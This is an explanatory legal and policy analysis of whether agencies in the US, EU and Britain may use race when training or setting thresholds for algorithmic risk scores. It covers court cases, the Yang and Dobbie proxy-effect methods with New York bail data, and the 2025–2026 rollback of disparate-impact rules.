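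The main precedent for the challenger is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters a promotion exam and threw out the results because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the firefighters who would have been promoted. Fear of a lawsuit over the exam's unequal effects would have excused the city only if it had a strong basis in evidence for thinking it would lose. The Court decided the case under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, and did not rule on the constitutional question.

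The Court also wrote that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to be fair to people of every race. Pauline Kim relies on this distinction in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), which argues that *Ricci* does not stop an organisation from checking a model for bias and changing it for future use. On this reading, the county's legal position is stronger if it compares models on past records and chooses one before scoring this year's residents. If it switches models after scoring them and seeing the racial make-up of the list, its position is much closer to New Haven's.

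The closest recent cases concern schools. Fairfax County, Virginia, dropped the admissions test for a selective high school and reserved places for the best pupils at each middle school, partly to make the intake more diverse. Asian American applicants' share of offers fell from about 73% to 54%. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. An appeals court also upheld a similar policy in Boston, and the Supreme Court declined to hear that case too. These refusals set no national precedent, and two justices dissented from the one in the Fairfax case.

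The federal government takes a stricter view. In July 2025 guidance to recipients of federal money, the Attorney General treated neutral criteria as unlawful if an organisation picks them as stand-ins for race. An agency would have a better defence if it could show that model 2 also served another purpose, such as finding people the records describe poorly.

### Using race only in training

Constrained training does not require the agency to know the race of the people it is scoring, so supporters can argue that the agency never treats two people with the same record differently. Opponents can reply that the agency used race to choose the model's weights, and that some people lost places as a result.

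Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, make the most detailed case for allowing race in training. They want to remove what they call proxy effects, not to equalise recall or error rates. Proxy effects arise when a model without race puts extra weight on inputs that are correlated with race.

In an invented example, 40 of 50 Black defendants and 15 of 50 white defendants have a criminal record. If a model of missed court dates includes race, a record adds 54 percentage points to the predicted risk and being Black adds 33. Leaving race out raises the weight on a record to 71 points. The extra 17 points are the proxy effect, which arises because a record then partly stands in for race.

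Yang and Dobbie's first method trains the model with race and then enters the same value for everyone:

$$\text{predicted risk}_i = 0.038 + 0.541\times\text{record}_i + 0.330\times\bar R .$$

Here $\text{record}_i$ is 1 for a defendant with a record and 0 for one without, and $\bar R$ is the Black share of all defendants, which is 0.5. The predicted risk is 74% for anyone with a record and 20% for anyone without one, whatever their race. In the model that simply leaves race out, the corresponding predictions are 82% and 11%.

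| Average predicted risk in the example | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Race used as an input | 80% | 20% |
| Race left out | 67% | 32% |
| Proxy effects removed | 64% | 37% |

The second method trains the model on white defendants only, as Berk and Elzarka did. Both methods leave a racial gap because Black defendants in the example are more likely to have a record. Yang and Dobbie accept this gap as lawful, but they concede that their methods do not correct for records that exaggerate past offending because of biased policing.

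The test of both methods used 264,379 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a Black or white man was released before trial. About 76% of the defendants were Black. The test assumes that a court releases a fixed share of the defendants, starting with those least likely to miss a court date.

| Share released | Result | Race left out | Proxy effects removed | Trained on white defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
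| 50% | Black share of those released | 69.5% | 70.4% | 70.3% |
| 50% | Missed court dates | 8.38% | 8.40% | 8.42% |
| 70% | Black share of those released | 71.8% | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| 70% | Missed court dates | 10.20% | 10.23% | 10.29% |
| 90% | Black share of those released | 74.3% | 74.3% | 74.5% |
| 90% | Missed court dates | 12.61% | 12.60% | 12.90% |

When half of defendants are released, removing proxy effects raises the Black share of those released by 0.9 points. Yang and Dobbie estimate that 1,700 more Black defendants would be released citywide over the five years. Because the total is fixed, 1,700 fewer white defendants would be released. They also report only eight extra missed court appearances, but this doesn't match their own results, in which a rise of 0.02 points over the same number of releases comes to roughly 40, still very few.

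The benefit shrinks at more realistic release rates. At 70%, close to the share New York released, removing proxy effects adds 0.4 points to the Black share, and training on white defendants adds nothing. At 90%, removing proxy effects makes almost no difference. Excluding race as an input matters far more. With half of the defendants released, a model that used race would reduce the Black share to 63.6%. The New York results give an agency little reason to risk a lawsuit by removing proxy effects. Removing them could matter more elsewhere, if race added more to the predictions or the other inputs were more closely correlated with it.

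Yang and Dobbie offer two legal defences. The first is that strict scrutiny should not apply, because the method uses race to keep race from affecting anyone's score. This is a good argument and fits a legal tradition that objects to treating individuals as members of groups, but courts might not accept it. It also helps an agency less if the agency trains a model to equalise recall, because the aim then is to change the results for groups.

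Their second defence, from 2020, is that the method would survive strict scrutiny because correcting historical bias in the data is a compelling interest. That argument has since become harder to sustain.

Agencies are already generally cautious about using race. None of the eight widely used criminal justice tools that Yang and Dobbie reviewed had race as an input. Virginia's sentencing commission excluded race even though it predicted reoffending well, and acknowledged that this sacrificed some accuracy. Yang and Dobbie note that no settled precedent required these choices.

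### Separate thresholds by race

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ended the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The Court treated admissions as zero-sum, so favouring some applicants because of their race disadvantages others. That reasoning applies easily to a list with a fixed number of places. The Court also found the universities' racial categories imprecise and their goals too vague for a court to measure, and objected that the programmes had no end date.

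Outside higher education, the Court named only two interests it had recently accepted as compelling: remedying specific, identified discrimination that had broken the law, and preventing imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot. A general wish to make recall equal across racial groups is neither of these.

When the county moves 12 places from A to B, some people in A lose their places to people in B with lower scores because of their group, which is plainly a racial classification. Adding places for B without removing anyone from A would reduce the harm, but it would not avoid strict scrutiny, because someone in A with the same score as a person in one of the new places would still be turned away. In 1991, Congress banned the use of different cut-off scores by race on employment tests.

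Three scholars have argued that the law leaves more room than this:

- **Kim**, in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), argues that taking race into account to remove unfairness from a model is different from giving a racial preference. Nobody is entitled to the particular model that would have selected them, so an agency that builds a better one does not necessarily take anything away.
- **Jason Bent**, in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), expects courts to treat a fairness constraint that uses race as differential treatment. Bent nevertheless concludes that both civil rights law and the Constitution leave room to justify it as affirmative action.
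- **Deborah Hellman**, in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), argues that the law does not forbid every use of race within an algorithm. A lender's model, for example, could use race to decide how to interpret frequent changes of address, which may make it both fairer and more accurate.

None of these arguments gives separate thresholds much legal protection today. Kim's argument is strongest for changes made while building a model. Hellman's concerns how to interpret the evidence about a person, but agencies apply a threshold after the model has turned that evidence into a score. Bent addresses the problem most directly, but wrote before the Harvard decision narrowed the grounds for affirmative action.

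A defender of equal recall could add that its target is exact, unlike Harvard's goals, and that the adjustment stops once the gap closes. That answers the complaint about vagueness, but a court could still see the adjustment as racial balancing, which the Supreme Court has repeatedly rejected as a goal in itself.

An agency has the best case for separate thresholds when police catch reoffenders at different rates in the two groups, as in the earlier example. It could argue that it needs two thresholds to treat equally risky people alike, but it would have to prove the difference in catch rates, which is rarely possible. If the agency itself had caused the difference by breaking the law, it might be able to justify separate thresholds as a remedy that ended once the harm was repaired.

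Oregon set thresholds by race from 2018 to 2022. That shows the method is practical, but it does not make it lawful.

### The duty to consider a less discriminatory alternative

For half a century, federal regulations went further than the Constitution. A state or local agency that received federal money could violate Title VI rules through a policy with unequal effects, even if nobody intended them. This is called disparate-impact liability. In 2019, according to Sun and Gerchick, 26 federal agencies had such rules. A case went through three steps:

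1. The complainant showed that a policy harmed one racial group disproportionately.
2. The agency showed a substantial legitimate justification for the policy.
3. The complainant could still win by identifying an alternative that served the same purpose with less disparity.

A complainant in the county could have pointed to model 2 at the third step. The county would then have had to explain why one more correct name in 100 justified the wider gap in recall.

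Cases like this were difficult to bring. Complainants had to identify the alternative themselves, usually without the agency's data or rejected models. Sun and Gerchick point out that an agency could dispute whether an alternative was less discriminatory, since measures of fairness conflict. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court had ruled that private people could not sue under these regulations, which left enforcement to federal departments.

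It was never settled whether an agency had to search for a better model. Scholars disagreed about whether an organisation could be said to refuse an alternative it had never looked for. Emily Black and colleagues argued in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that companies covered by employment, housing and credit laws should have to search, because model multiplicity makes it likely that a fairer model exists. They were proposing a reading of the law that no court had established as a general rule.

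### What changed in 2025 and 2026

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible (Federal Register, 2025). The order required federal agencies to give enforcement of that liability low priority, and it required the Attorney General to begin repealing the Title VI regulations that provided for it.

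The Department of Justice changed its own regulations on December 10, 2025. It deleted the ban on methods of administration that have the effect of discriminating by race, along with a provision that allowed, and sometimes required, affirmative action. It issued the rule without asking for public comment. Other departments followed:

- The Commerce Department's rule appeared in the Federal Register (2026) in April.
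- The Department of Transportation (2026) ended this liability in June.
- HHS, the federal health department, announced its rule on July 23, with immediate effect.
- The Department of Education (2026) published its rule the next day.

The Justice and HHS rules matter most here because those departments fund courts, police, health care and child protection. Both departments will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination, but a disparity alone no longer breaks their rules.

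The Department of Justice argues that Title VI itself bans only intentional discrimination, and that fear of liability pushed agencies into balancing their results by race. *Sandoval* supports the first argument, although the Court there assumed, without deciding, that the regulations were valid. The second argument is a reasonable objection to separate thresholds but a much weaker one to other remedies. In the simulated change to tax audits, for example, looking for all unpaid tax reduced a racial disparity without classifying anyone by race.

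How much agencies will change is hard to predict. *Justice Department Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* (Hontos, Sullivan and Gillespie, 2025) describes the end of a 50-year-old regime, yet the Department calls its own enforcement since 2001 "minimal and sporadic". It had just over 100 active Title VI investigations and reviews of its grants between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, and it does not know how many concerned only unequal effects. The rules may have had more effect by deterring agencies than through enforcement. Education Week (2026) reports that school districts had tried alternatives to ordinary discipline in response to concern about racial disparities, and that this "compliance effect" may now disappear.

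The executive order could not repeal statutes. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* notes that Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and that courts have also recognised it in housing law. So a city that uses a model to hire staff can still face a private lawsuit over unequal effects, even if federal officials do not pursue the case. These laws do not cover most of the tools described so far, such as those for bail, outreach and child protection.

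### White House rules for federal agencies

Federal agencies also have to follow guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (OMB, 2025) covers even simple statistical models and sets minimum practices for "high-impact" uses. Tools for bail, parole, recidivism and access to benefits are presumed to be high-impact. PATTERN, the federal prison tool, clearly belongs to this group.

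Before using such a tool, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment, which someone not involved in developing the tool must review. The assessment covers possible effects on civil rights, plans to reduce unlawful discrimination and, where relevant, the data on legally protected groups. The agency must then monitor the tool and offer human review of decisions where appropriate. It had until April 2026 to document these practices. It must stop using a tool that does not comply, although its chief AI officer can grant waivers.

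Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, compare this document with the Biden administration's 2024 version and find that it keeps most of the earlier structure but gives bias and equity lower priority. The document does not require equal recall or error rates, or a search for a less discriminatory model. It also does not bind states and counties, which run most of the tools studied here. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets contract terms for large language models, so it has little bearing on risk scores.

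### Where state law differs

Many states have their own disparate-impact laws, as Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* notes. The clearest example for public agencies is the Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003, which lets people sue state and local governments over methods of administration with racially discriminatory effects. *Sandoval* prevented almost exactly this kind of suit under federal rules. An Illinois county therefore still has a strong reason to compare models and record why it chose one.

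California's rules for state-funded programmes cover discriminatory effects, and its constitution has banned racial preferences in public employment, education and contracting since 1996. An agency subject to both would do best to look for a model that has smaller racial disparities and does not use race.

The federal government could also challenge state protections. Executive Order 14281 told the Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact laws, and GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* reports that another order, in December 2025, seeks to limit state regulation of AI. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so the outcome depends on Congress and the courts.

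### The European Union

European agencies have trouble getting data on race in the first place, because EU data protection law bans processing information about racial or ethnic origin, with limited exceptions. The ban does not list nationality, which may help explain why Amsterdam tested its welfare model by nationality.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds an exception for high-risk systems, which include many used in public benefits, policing and courts. Under Article 10(5), the provider of such a system, which can be an agency that builds its own, may process sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. The provider must restrict access to the sensitive data, withhold them from other organisations, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

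This permits measurement and probably some uses of race in training, since the article covers correction as well as detection. It does not authorise different thresholds for different groups. An EU directive of 2000 bans direct racial discrimination in areas such as employment, education and social protection. It lets member states take positive action to compensate for disadvantage, but it is unclear how far that could cover a scoring rule.

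Under the Act as passed, most high-risk rules were to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and policing. It also proposed that the permission to process sensitive data cover other AI systems too.

### Britain's equality duty

British law comes closest to requiring agencies to look for bias. Under section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, public authorities must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. They must consider these aims properly but don't have to reach any particular result.

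The Court of Appeal applied the public sector equality duty to software in *Bridges v. South Wales Police* (2020). The police had used facial recognition in public places without taking reasonable steps to find out whether it was less accurate for women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer had refused, for commercial reasons, to share details of its training data. The court had no clear evidence that the software was biased, but it ruled that failing to check breached the duty. An agency that buys a risk score therefore cannot use a vendor's claim that its test results are secret as an excuse for not checking for bias.

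British data protection law lets an authority process ethnicity data to monitor equality between groups, but that permission does not cover decisions about a particular person. An authority that wanted separate thresholds for different racial groups would need another legal basis for using the data, and would have to avoid direct race discrimination, which the Equality Act generally does not allow anyone to justify. The Act does permit proportionate positive action for groups that are disadvantaged or under-represented. An outreach programme might qualify, but a rule that detained people at different levels of risk according to race almost certainly would not.
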